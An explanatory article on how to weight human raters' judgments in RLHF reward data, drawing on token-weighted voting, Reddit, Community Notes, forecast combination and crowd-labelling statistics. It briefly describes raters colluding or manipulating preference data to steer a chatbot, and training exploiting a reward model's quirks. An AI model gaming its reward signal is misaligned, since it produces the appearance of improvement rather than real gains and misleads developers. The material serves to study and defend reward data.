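# What token-weighted voting, Reddit karma and Community Notes teach about weighting human raters in AI reward data

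## How platforms and AI developers turn many ratings into one score

Anyone who combines many people's ratings into a single score has to decide how much each person's rating counts. Developers of AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face this decision when they train a model on human judgments of its answers. Online platforms faced it earlier and made different choices. Steemit, a blogging site that pays its authors in cryptocurrency, weights each vote by the voter's tokens. The discussion site Reddit counts every account's vote equally. Community Notes, the feature through which users of the social network X attach corrections to posts, relies on agreement between people who usually disagree.

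Token-weighted voting, Reddit karma and Community Notes have all run long enough for people to try to cheat them and for researchers to study what happened. That experience is useful to AI developers to the extent that rating chatbot answers resembles voting on a website. The resemblance is close for some kinds of rating, but fairly loose for the kind used in the best-known published training programmes.

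### From comparisons to a reward

After its first round of training, a language model continues a text in whatever way its training text makes likely, even if the result is rude, false or useless. To push it toward answers people prefer, developers collect human ratings or comparisons of its outputs, called reward data. Usually a rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people are asked to choose answers rather than write them because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. The choice is only relative, since the rater picks one even when both answers are wrong.

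Developers then need to get from a pile of choices to a score for any answer, including answers nobody has rated. For this they fit a reward model, a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. The link between that number and the choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

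Here r(A) is the reward of answer A, and σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every reward changes nothing. Fitting the model means adjusting the network until the choices that raters really made come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all comparisons:

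L = − Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Finally, the developer trains the language model against the reward model. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes using RLHF to build InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a penalty during training kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

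A voting site's score sorts posts that already exist, while a reward score is used to train a model and so shapes everything it writes afterwards. Training can exploit any oddity in that score. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured this at the AI company Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained language models with one reward model and checked the results with the other. The two reward models broadly agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the one used in training gave higher average scores, so some of the apparent improvement came from fitting the peculiarities of its half of the data.

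### Where a rater weight enters

A rater weight is the number that sets how much one rater's judgment counts. The simplest place for it is in front of each term of the loss:

L = − Σ w · log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

where w belongs to the rater who made the comparison. A weight of 2 has the same effect as entering all of that rater's comparisons twice, and a weight of 0 removes them. If many people compare the same two answers, the loss is smallest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals the weighted share of votes for A. With 60% of the weight behind A, the fitted gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. So for a single pair the reward model reports a weighted average of the votes, passed through a logarithm.

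Leaving w out sets it to 1 for every comparison, so a rater's total influence is the number of comparisons that rater made. Bai and colleagues treated all comparisons as "of equal weight", and noticed early in the project that roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of the data, or 4% each on average. If another 80 people had shared the remaining 20%, each would have had 0.25%, a sixteenth of the influence. Nobody decided to give the busiest workers more influence, and no tally would have revealed it, because each worker was choosing between answers in their own conversation. Giving every rater an equal 1/n share would require dividing the weight of each comparison by the number of comparisons its rater made.

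Ouyang and colleagues averaged the loss over each prompt's pairs to keep prompts with long rankings from dominating. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, while ranking four yields only 6.

When developers pool raters who want different things, their choice of loss function is also a choice of voting rule, whether or not they notice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry fit to such a pool implicitly applies the Borda count, an election rule that gives an option one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Suppose three raters rank A over B over C, two rank B over C over A, and the developer collects every pair equally often. A majority puts A first, yet B wins by 7 points to 6, because nobody ranks B last. If the developer doubles the weight of the first three raters, A wins by 12 to 10. An and Du (2026),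 in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, write more generally that "loss functions act as implicit aggregation rules".

When several raters judge the same pair, a developer can also weight the comparison by how much they agree. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) criticize common training methods for treating a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote. They multiply each comparison's loss by a weight that rises with the agreement among its raters, with more reliable raters counting for more. When the method's scaling constant is 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 split among equally reliable raters gets 0.51. They apply this to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

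A weight can also go elsewhere in the formula, which changes what the number means. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) put it inside the sigmoid, as σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), with one β per rater. β is 1 for an ideal rater, 0 for a spammer who clicks at random, and −1 for an adversary who systematically prefers the worse answer. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead attaches a weight to each comparison and treats it as the probability that the label matches the true preference. A weight of one half in front of the loss counts a comparison as half a vote. A β of one half describes a rater who picks the better answer 73% of the time on a pair where an ideal rater would pick it 88% of the time. A label with a one-half chance of being reversed carries no information. Anyone comparing published "reliability weights" should check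 which kind each paper uses.

Developers rarely know in advance which raters are reliable, so methods of this kind estimate the weights from the same comparisons they are meant to clean. In the formula of Shejole and colleagues, flipping the sign of every reward and every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons alone cannot distinguish a pool of honest raters from a pool of liars with the opposite tastes. Developers need a further assumption, generally that most raters are honest. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* explicitly assumes that most comparisons are reliable. This assumption is mild when raters are merely careless, but raters who coordinate would try to make it false.

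### Three platform rules, one weighted average

A post's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is a vote, 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and each w is the weight given to that vote. The weights add up to 1. If 90 voters from one political camp all approve of a post and 10 from a rival camp all reject it, equal weights give the post a score of 0.9.

Stake weighting weights each vote in proportion to the tokens the voter holds. Steemit works this way, and its votes also influence how newly created tokens are paid out. Suppose 90 of 100 voters support a post and 10 oppose it. If one opponent holds 1,000 tokens and every other voter holds one, the supporters hold 90 of the 1,099 tokens, so the post scores 0.08.

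Equal weighting gives each of the n raters a weight of 1/n, and the post scores 0.90. Reddit counts votes this way. An account's karma, the running total it earns from other people's votes on its posts and comments, is a mark of reputation and does not give the account's own votes more weight.

Bridging scores an item by the support it gets across groups that usually disagree. The simplest version averages the ratings within each camp, then averages the camps, which gives 0.50 here. This gives each member of the small camp nine times the weight of each member of the large one. A stricter version takes the lower of the two camp averages, which gives the post a score of 0. Community Notes is a form of bridging, but it infers people's leanings from their past ratings instead of sorting them into two named camps.

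### Four failures

Plutocracy means that the few people who hold most of the weight control the outcome. Stake weighting explicitly allows this by giving more voting power to people who hold more tokens. Reward data has no tokens, but twenty crowdworkers who supply four fifths of the comparisons still hold a majority of the weight, and giving reliable raters more weight could concentrate it further.

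Sybil accounts are many accounts run by one person to gain extra votes. Equal weighting is the rule most exposed to them. Fifty fake accounts added to a hundred honest voters hold a third of the vote. Under stake weighting they gain nothing, because 1,000 tokens spread over fifty accounts are still 1,000 tokens. This is the best argument for stake weighting, but the rule also gives wealthier voters more power. Under bridging, fake accounts that all lean one way add little, so an attacker has to build a convincing record on both sides.

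Raters collude when they coordinate their votes to move an outcome away from what their separate judgments would give. They don't need fake accounts, only a common interest and a way to find each other. Collusion is hard to prove because two raters who honestly agree can produce the same data as two who have made a deal.

Pay can also reward the wrong behaviour. A rater who earns a fixed sum per comparison earns most by clicking fastest, and a rater who earns a bonus for matching the majority does best by guessing what the majority will say. Shejole and colleagues list revenue-maximising spam among the ordinary reasons for bad labels. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality work on Upwork, a freelance site where they could easily pay by the hour, than on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers earn by the task. But the Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and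 supplied about 80% of the data. When every comparison has a weight of 1, a worker paid by the task who hurries gets both more money and more influence over the model.

### What separates a platform from a labelling programme

Five differences determine whether a platform's failure, or the fix for it, has an equivalent in reward data. They also split reward data into two kinds. Some comes from annotators a developer hires, often through a specialist vendor. The rest comes from a product's ordinary users, who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down or choose between two answers.

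| | Voting platform | Hired annotators | Open user feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Open, or nearly so | Screening and a contract | Anyone with access to the product |
| Choice of items | Voters choose | Developer assigns the task | Users write the prompts and choose when to rate |
| Sale of weight | Tokens freely, accounts covertly | Difficult | Accounts covertly |
| Scores | Mostly public | Hidden | Hidden |
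| Gain from manipulation | Money, attention, influence | Pay for less work | Influence over the model's answers |

Control over who can rate matters most for stopping Sybil accounts. A vendor that checks identities and pays people by name largely prevents them, while a thumbs-up button is exposed to them, as Reddit is. Control over who rates which item matters for stopping collusion. People who want to promote a post can all go to it, but annotators who receive items from a queue cannot arrange to rate the same one. Ratings solicited from people the system picked for an item therefore resist organised voting in a way that volunteered ratings do not. Hired raters may still have some choice, however. The crowdworkers in Bai and colleagues' study wrote their own side of the conversation, so they partly chose what they were judging.

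People can buy control of a score if voting weight is transferable, as it is with tokens, which are made to be traded. An annotator's reliability score isn't designed for trading, although a person could earn a good score honestly and then sell the login. Visible scores let voters follow the crowd and let someone paying bribes confirm that the bribed votes arrived. Annotators see no running total, and nobody outside the developer can easily tell how one thumbs-down changed a reward model. This secrecy makes manipulation harder to aim, but also harder for outsiders to detect.

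A hired annotator mostly has a reason to save effort and little reason to care which answer wins, so the research on lazy and badly paid raters fits this person much better than the platform research on organised manipulation. The manipulation research is more relevant to a user who wants a chatbot to recommend a product or excuse a politician. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in a philosophical paper also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, count such manipulation among the known weaknesses of the method, with the example of a malicious rater who gives high marks to clearly unethical answers.

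The same paper shows how much the two pools of raters can differ. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test that included flagging sensitive speech and ranking answers. ChatGPT's feedback buttons were available to users in 193 countries by January 2024. That widens the range of people, but users choose whether to press a button, and González Barman and colleagues expect those who do to be younger and better educated than the general public. Lambert adds that some applications train on these clicks directly while others use them only to compare models, and that the balance of human and AI-generated preference data behind the newest models is unknown. Lambert's teaching deck *Lecture 8* lists as an open question whether labels that people produce at work reflect what end users want.

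### What a rater is for

Whether some raters should count more than others depends on what the developer wants from them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles for raters.

One view is that annotators extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to judge themselves. The right answer is then whatever the designers would have said, and they can overrule an annotator whenever they like. This justifies giving more weight to raters whose past labels are closer to the designers' own. Coyne places Ouyang and colleagues here, noting that they counted it against applicants to agree with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Rejecting an applicant amounts to giving their ratings a weight of zero.

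Annotators may instead supply evidence, and the right weighting then depends on what the evidence is about. If the question is whether a chatbot gave the correct dose of a medicine, expertise should count, and reliability weighting (more weight to raters whose past judgments proved accurate or consistent) is appropriate. If the question is whether the community would find a joke offensive, a rater who disagrees with the others may be reporting a real minority view, and giving that rater less weight for inconsistency discards information the developer wanted to measure. The weights should instead make the pool resemble the community. A group that makes up 5% of the raters and 20% of the public would need four times the weight its numbers give it. Weighting cannot represent a group that has no raters, however. In the voluntary survey of InstructGPT's labellers that González Barman and colleagues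 reproduce, no respondent was 65 or older.

In the remaining role, authority, raters have a say because they represent the public, like members of a small legislature drawn from it at random. Their ratings can't be right or wrong by any external standard, so a reliability score has nothing to measure, and one person, one vote is the natural starting point. But Coyne allows that when a majority and a minority of raters have very different preferences, the authority and evidence roles may both call for weighting by group membership, though the extension role probably would not. González Barman and colleagues ask whether under-represented raters, such as elderly people, should count for more, but leave the question open. None of the three roles gives any obvious reason to weight people by their money.

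Coyne's sharpest criticism is for programmes that mix the roles. A developer who describes raters as representatives of the public, and then drops those who disagree with the designers, removes the independence that gave the raters their authority. Coyne proposes splitting the work by type of question, with separate raters, instructions and aggregation rules for each. This would cost more, and the developer would still have to decide how much each type of question counts in the final model. But it would allow a rater with pharmacy training to have extra weight on questions about doses and the same weight as anyone else on whether a chatbot should take a side in a disputed election.

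## Mathematical models of unequal weights: when they help and when they hurt

A developer who gives a rater with pharmacy training more weight on questions about doses has to choose how much more. Statistics gives an exact answer if the raters' errors are independent and average out to zero, and the developer knows how large each rater's errors usually are. Most problems with unequal weights start when one of these conditions fails.

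### The best weights for independent raters

Suppose several raters each give an answer a numerical score, and the score it deserves is q. Rater i reports q plus an error with variance σᵢ², meaning the average of the squared error. The developer takes a weighted average of the reports, with weights that add up to 1. Independent errors partly cancel, and the error of the average has variance

V = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + … + wₙ²σₙ²

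Adding a sliver of weight to rater i raises V at the rate 2wᵢσᵢ². If that rate differed between two raters, the developer could lower V by moving weight toward the one with the lower rate. At the minimum the rate must therefore be the same for everybody, which gives

wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σₙ²)

The best weight for a rater is proportional to 1/variance of their errors. *On Ensembling vs Merging* (2021) derives the same rule for combining the predictions of several statistical models. A rater whose errors are typically twice as large as another's has four times the variance and should get a quarter of the weight.

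Take two accurate raters with a variance of 1 and a noisy one with a variance of 4.

| Accurate rater 1 | Accurate rater 2 | Noisy rater | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 0.44 (the minimum) |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.82 |

The best weights cut the error variance by a third compared with equal weights. Dropping the noisy rater does slightly less well, because even a noisy opinion carries some information. Giving the noisy rater 80% of the weight makes the error variance almost four times as large as it is with equal weights.

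In the last row, an accurate rater holds 90% of the weight and the noisy one has less than under equal weighting, yet the result is still worse than with equal weights. Concentration alone does the harm, because the average is now nearly one person's opinion and there is almost nothing to cancel that person's errors. When all raters are equally accurate, V is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, so an unequally weighted pool is equivalent to only 1/(w₁² + … + wₙ²) equally weighted raters. The earlier pool, in which 20 crowdworkers supply 4% of the comparisons each and another 80 people supply 0.25% each, is equivalent to about 31. Careless slips average out over many comparisons whoever makes them, but a worker's persistent quirks, such as a fondness for long answers, average out only as well as they would among 31 people.

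Reward data mostly consists of choices between two answers. For these, the best weight for a rater who picks the better answer with probability p is proportional to log(p/(1 − p)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the better rater outvotes five of the weaker ones but not six. A rater who guesses at random gets zero. If all raters are equally competent, their weights are equal, and *Vote Delegation with Unknown Preferences* (2021) proves that equal weights then give the majority its best chance of choosing correctly. *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) points out that an unweighted majority leaves information unused when competence differs.

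All this assumes that the developer knows which raters are accurate. Suppose the developer knows that one of the three raters in the table is noisy, but picks the wrong one and gives the small weight to an accurate rater. The error variance rises to 1.00. Compared with equal weighting, a correct guess lowers the variance by 0.22 and a wrong guess raises it by 0.33, so the developer has to be right more than 60% of the time to do better than equal weighting, while a random guess is right a third of the time.

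Economists faced this problem decades ago when they combined forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports that a simple average often beats sophisticated weighting schemes. This persistent finding is known as the forecast combination puzzle. Much of the explanation is that good weights are hard to estimate. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), estimated weights can vary so much that they are often further from the true best weights than equal weights are. Unequal weights need a good deal of evidence about each rater before they improve on equal weights.

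### When tokens set the weights

Platforms that weight votes by tokens don't measure voters' accuracy. Their designers argue that people with more tokens will vote better because they have more to lose from a bad decision. Tsoukalas and Falk (2020) examined this argument mathematically in *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing*.

In the model, a product has an unknown quality q, and all voters start with the same rough guess about it. Each voter then privately receives a signal equal to q plus noise, and some voters' signals are noisier than others'. Voters each submit a number, and the platform averages the numbers, weighted by tokens. The platform is worth more the closer this average is to q, and voters share that value in proportion to the tokens they hold. Nobody wants a wrong answer, and there are no bribes or favourite posts, so the model is about as favourable a test of stake weighting as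 one could design.

Tsoukalas and Falk consider two kinds of voter. A truthful voter reports their best estimate, which falls between their private signal and the shared starting guess. A strategic voter submits the number that would make the platform's average most accurate, given how the others vote.

If all voters are strategic, the token weights make no difference to the platform's estimate. Say there are two voters, the starting guess of quality is 1, and both voters receive a signal of 4. If the guess and both signals are equally uncertain, the best estimate is their average, 3. Each voter believes the quality is 2.5, the average of the starting guess and their own signal. The voter with 20% of the tokens votes 6 to make up for the small weight, and the voter with 80% votes 2.25. The platform computes 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2.25 = 3, which matches the best estimate. In general, each voter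 scales their signal's influence on their vote by the inverse of their token share, so the weights cancel, and the platform would reach the same estimate by counting everyone equally. Tsoukalas and Falk add that if individual ratings are visible, readers who take the 6 as that voter's real opinion will be misled.

This requires each voter to know how accurate all the others are and to exaggerate by exactly the right amount for their own share of the tokens. Even one truthful voter makes the estimate less accurate, unless their share of the tokens happens to give their signal exactly the right influence. If the voter with 20% of the tokens reports 2.5 instead of 6, their signal has a tenth of the influence on the estimate instead of a third. The other voter hasn't seen that signal, so they can't make up the difference and can only rely more on their own. The error variance ends up about 25%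 above the best possible. If the platform had weighted the two voters equally, the same honesty would have raised it by only 3%. Tsoukalas and Falk also prove that accuracy improves whenever truthful voters become strategic.

The truthful case is the relevant one for reward data, because a rater who chooses between two answers can't vote 6 and so can't undo a weight by exaggerating. The weights a developer picks, including bad ones, will therefore mostly keep their effect. Tsoukalas and Falk describe their model as less suitable for yes/no decisions.

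When all voters are truthful and equally well informed, equal weighting always beats stake weighting, and its lead grows as token holdings become more unequal. As in the last row of the table, favouring some voters gains nothing when all are equally accurate, and concentrating the weight leaves fewer errors to cancel out. Equal weighting is still imperfect, because each truthful voter hedges toward the shared starting guess and averaging the votes does not remove the hedge. If signals are as uncertain as the starting guess, even an infinite crowd's average lands only halfway between that guess and the truth.

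Stake weighting can beat equal weighting if some voters are better informed. In Tsoukalas and Falk's two-player example, player 1's signal has a standard deviation (typical error) of 1 and player 2's has 1.5. Stake weighting is more accurate than equal weighting when player 1 holds between 50% and about 89% of the tokens, which is roughly 40% of all possible splits. Above 89%, it is less accurate, even though the better-informed player has more power, because the average gives player 2's signal too little weight. The potential gains are also smaller than the potential losses. Stake weighting lowers the error variance by about 0.04 at the best split, where player 1 holds about 70% of the tokens, but raises it by about 0.50 if player 2 holds them all.

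The 40% figure depends on treating every split of the tokens as equally likely. If the better-informed player always held at least half, with every such split equally likely, stake weighting would win about 77% of the time. Whether stake weighting helps therefore depends on whether wealth rises with knowledge, which the model cannot settle. The model does show that, for stake weighting to help, wealth must not rise too steeply with knowledge. This is a concern in practice. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) reports that in token-governed organisations, voters who each hold over 5% of a proposal's vote control 76.2% of the voting power.

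### Why large holders try harder

So far the voters' accuracy has been fixed, which leaves out the main argument for stake weighting, that it makes people research before they vote. Tsoukalas and Falk therefore added an earlier stage in which each voter can put in effort to get a more accurate signal. They made all the voters strategic to give stake weighting its best case.

Voters with more tokens put in more effort, as the platforms advertise, because they own more of the gain from an accurate decision. They would work just as hard if the platform counted every vote equally and still paid out by tokens, so the extra voting power from stake weighting isn't what motivates them.

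Voters also put in less effort than would be best for the group, because each does all of their own research but receives only a fraction of the benefit. Less-informed voters free-ride on better-informed ones. When all voters start out equally accurate, an even split of the tokens gives the most accurate result. Large holders work harder under an uneven split, but their extra effort doesn't make up for the effort that everyone else withholds. When voters differ, the ideal split can be very uneven. In one version of the model, where voters start with only a vague guess and accuracy improves in proportion to effort, the ideal token share rises with the cube of precision (1/variance), so a voter with twice the precision of another should hold eight times as many tokens.

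*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) makes a more favourable case for large holders. A "whale", or very large holder, has a strong financial reason to find well-informed delegates and lend them votes. The venture capital firm a16z has done something like this with a large part of its tokens. But the argument requires the token's price to reflect the project's value. It too depends on ownership, since a whale who benefits from good decisions would want good delegates under any voting rule.

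Most annotators own no share in the model they help to train, so a larger weight gives them no reason to work harder unless money comes with it. Even tying money to weight may not be enough. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (2026) models blockchains whose users vote through representatives. In the model, effort raises both a representative's voting weight and their pay, which comes out of a fixed budget. If costs rise in proportion to effort and all representatives behave alike, the advantage of a committee of representatives over following prior beliefs shrinks to zero as the committee grows.

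### Unequal weights when people want different things

Tsoukalas and Falk assumed that voters share a goal and that there is a right answer. *A Puff of Steem* (Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues, 2018) models voters who simply like different posts, as people on a blogging site do, and uses Steemit's voting rules and settings.

In the model by Kiayias and colleagues, each voter likes each post to some degree between 0 and 1. A post's ideal score is the sum of these numbers, with every voter counted equally. Voters look at the first few posts on a shared list and vote for the one they like best, at a strength equal to how much they like it. Each vote raises the post's actual score in proportion to the voter's stake and uses some of the voter's "voting power", a reserve that limits voting and refills over time. Kiayias and colleagues asked whether the post with the highest ideal score would finish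 at the top of the list if everyone voted honestly.

With unequal stakes, no such guarantee is possible. Their counterexample needs only two voters who care, say one with 10 tokens and one with 6. On a scale from 0 to 1, the richer voter likes the first post at 1 and the second at 0.2, while the poorer voter likes the first at 0 and the second at 1. The second post should win by 1.2 to 1. Weighted by tokens, however, the first post gets 10 × 1 = 10 and the second gets 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 1 = 8, so the first post wins. A similar pair of posts exists for any difference in stakes.

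The theorem is about the worst case. It guarantees that the rule will fail on some list of posts, but not on many, and a tiny difference in stakes causes failures only for near-ties. It also defines success by a standard that counts everyone equally, so a rule that counts people unequally was bound to fail somewhere. A reader who thinks larger investors deserve more say would reject that standard, but it is the right one for ratings meant to represent the public, which is the role Coyne calls authority.

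Equal stakes do not fully solve the problem. Under Steemit's settings, a full-strength vote uses about 2% of a voter's reserve, which takes 2.4 hours to refill. A post accepts votes for seven days, so each voter has time for 70 votes at full power. With up to 70 posts and equal stakes, honest voting always produces the correct order. With more than 70, voters run low and some of their votes count for less than others, so weights are unequal within one person's votes even though stakes are equal between people. Kiayias and colleagues prove that some list will then have the wrong post at the top. A developer who discounted busy annotators' later comparisons to limit their influence could cause a similar distortion if those comparisons covered different kinds of prompt from the earlier ones.

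The simulations are consistent with the theorem. With 270 honest voters, 70 posts and equal stakes, the list reached the correct order, but only at the very end of the voting period. With 300 voters and 100 posts, only the first three posts were in the right place when voting closed.

They also simulated a voting ring. One hundred honest voters rated 100 posts, and between 1 and 100 selfish voters voted only for one extra post, which nobody liked and which started at the bottom of the list. Small rings did not move their post up, but once the ring reached about half the number of honest voters, its post quickly overtook every honest one. How much the honest voters liked each post was spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 100 of them gave a typical post about 50 points. Fifty ring members voting at full strength could match that, although they made up only a third of all voters.

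All stakes were equal in this simulation, so stake weighting did not cause the ring's success. But since a vote's effect is proportional to stake, one person with a third of the tokens could have done the same alone. In the published version of the paper, Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues (2019) add that a single selfish voter is enough to almost completely ruin the list's order. However, their measure counts how many posts from the top down are in perfect order before the first error, so one swap near the top brings it close to zero even if the rest of the list is fine.

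### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Tokens are a poor guide to accuracy, and a developer would rather measure accuracy directly. If the right answers were known, the developer could count each rater's mistakes, but nobody would pay raters to answer questions with known answers except as a test. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate error rates without knowing the right answers. They were working on patient records, where observers make errors and the true answer may never be known.

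Their method alternates between guessing the answers and grading the raters. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips labelled for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, used it as follows:

1. Use everyone's labels to estimate the most likely answer for each clip.
2. Work out each rater's error rates as if those answers were correct.
3. Estimate the answers again, taking the error rates into account.
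4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or a set number of rounds has passed.

Patterns of agreement among raters can show how accurate each rater is, even without an answer key. Suppose three raters answer many yes/no questions, with yes and no equally often correct. Ann and Ben agree on 82% of the questions, and each of them agrees with Cal on 58%. If they make their mistakes independently and are better than chance, the only accuracies that fit these figures are 90% for Ann and Ben and 60% for Cal.

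Dawid-Skene can also learn which kinds of mistake a rater makes, such as calling bad answers good more often than the reverse. A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) suggests that this helps. With three labels per item and mistakes that depended on the true category, Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1% of the labels, while majority vote and a simpler form of reliability weighting both recovered 79.4%. When mistakes did not depend on the category and no annotator was hostile, Dawid-Skene recovered 88.7% and majority vote 85.4%, and the simpler weighting again gained nothing over majority vote. With three votes, weighting changes the outcome only if one rater counts for more than the other two together.

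Dawid and Skene assumed that items fall into distinct categories. This is wrong for quality that varies continuously, as the helpfulness of a chatbot's answer presumably does. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes another way of combining AI judges, proves that for continuous quality, Dawid-Skene reliably outperforms the plain mean only if the mean's own shortfall is large enough to outweigh the effect of this wrong assumption.

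### Shared errors

The more serious weakness is the independence assumption, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies as the key assumption of the Dawid-Skene model. Under this assumption, one rater's response carries no information about another's once the true answer is given, so raters can agree only because of the truth or by chance.

The same calculation fails if Ben and Cal always give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time, while Ann is still right 90% of the time. Ben and Cal then agree on every question, and each agrees with Ann on 58%. The calculation therefore puts Ben and Cal's accuracy at 100% and Ann's at only 58%. A developer who trusted it would ignore the best rater. Ben and Cal could agree this way without conspiring, for example if they had read the same misleading instructions or both preferred confident answers to correct ones.

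The best evidence on how common shared errors are comes from AI judges, language models that rate other models' answers and now supply part of the preference data used in training. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine such judges had an average correlation of 0.39. A panel of n judges with average correlation ρ is equivalent to roughly n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, which is 2.18 here. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges comparing pairs of answers were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, so even a unanimous verdict carried no more evidence than that. Choosing judges from different model families did not remove the problem. People who differ in background and training may share fewer errors, but these figures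 don't measure that.

Adding raters does not necessarily help. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove that there are cases where every judge is better than chance, but any method that assumes judges err independently keeps getting a fixed share of items wrong however many judges are added. On those items the judges err together, and the method treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence. A method that models the dependence can drive its error toward zero in the same cases.

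They also tested six AI judges on three tasks. Weights for individual accuracy improved on a plain majority vote by 1 to 3 percentage points. Modelling which judges tend to agree, and allowing that pattern to depend on the true answer, added another 7 to 8 points:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Dependence modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
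| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

So on these tasks, knowing how raters depend on one another helped more than knowing how accurate they are. For numerical scores, the best weights likewise depend on the correlations between errors as well as on their size. *Designing Independent Variation* (2026) gives an example with three equally noisy sources, two of which have errors correlated at 0.9. The best weights are about 26% for each of the correlated sources and 49% for the independent one, so the pair counts almost as a single source. These weights cut the error variance by 8.7% compared with equal weighting.

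A developer can catch some shared errors without knowing the answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked pairs of models about a claim and its opposite, such as "x > y" and "x < y". If both models accept both claims, both must have made a mistake. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because these look the same as agreement on the truth. It also works poorly on models that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones a developer would most want to use.

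### Setting weights centrally

Much of what goes wrong in these models comes from committing to a fixed weighting formula, which AI developers don't have to do. Steemit and similar platforms did so because they did not want anyone to be in charge. In an extension of their model, Tsoukalas and Falk let the platform set each voter's weight freely, and it then reached the best possible accuracy, provided it knew which voters were truthful. They doubted that this would be of much use to platforms founded on decentralisation. An AI developer doesn't need to be decentralised, so it can raise the weight of a good rater, lower the weights of two raters who always agree, and cap every rater's share to prevent concentration, all without asking the raters.

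It is hard to tell which raters are accurate. Agreement between raters is easy to measure, but it can make raters look skilled when they share a mistake. Test questions with known answers avoid this problem, but they take time and only cover matters that have a known answer. On 20 test questions, a rater who is right 60% of the time will outscore one who is right 70% of the time in about one case in five. On 400 questions, this happens about once in a thousand. Long-serving annotators can build up a record of that length, but people who press thumbs-up twice a year can't. Because developers know so little about the accuracy of these occasional raters, equal weights are the safer choice for them until researchers can show that unequal weights work better on real preference data.

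## Mathematical models of raters who misreport, collude or do not try

Raters who are merely inaccurate make the same mistakes however the developer uses their ratings, but others respond to the weighting rule. They may misreport their preferences to steer the model, make deals with each other, or stop reading the answers they rate. A rule that works well on honest raters can give these raters a reason to change their ratings.

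### What Gibbard's theorem rules out

The Borda count, which a Bradley-Terry fit implicitly applies, is easy to manipulate. In the earlier example with five raters, three rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A, so B beats A by 7 points to 6. If one of the three still truthfully ranks A first but falsely claims to prefer C to B, a point moves from B to C, which has only 2 points and no chance of winning, and A and B tie at 6. If a second of the three does the same, A wins by 6 to 5.

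No other voting rule fully solves this. Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* that any rule that picks one winner from voters' rankings, without using chance, must make one voter a dictator, limit the result to two possible outcomes, or sometimes reward a voter for misreporting. A rule that never rewards misreporting is called strategyproof. Asking for stars or points instead of rankings doesn't help, because Gibbard also proved that, with the same exceptions, no rule without chance gives every voter a best vote regardless of how the others vote, whatever kind of ballot it uses.

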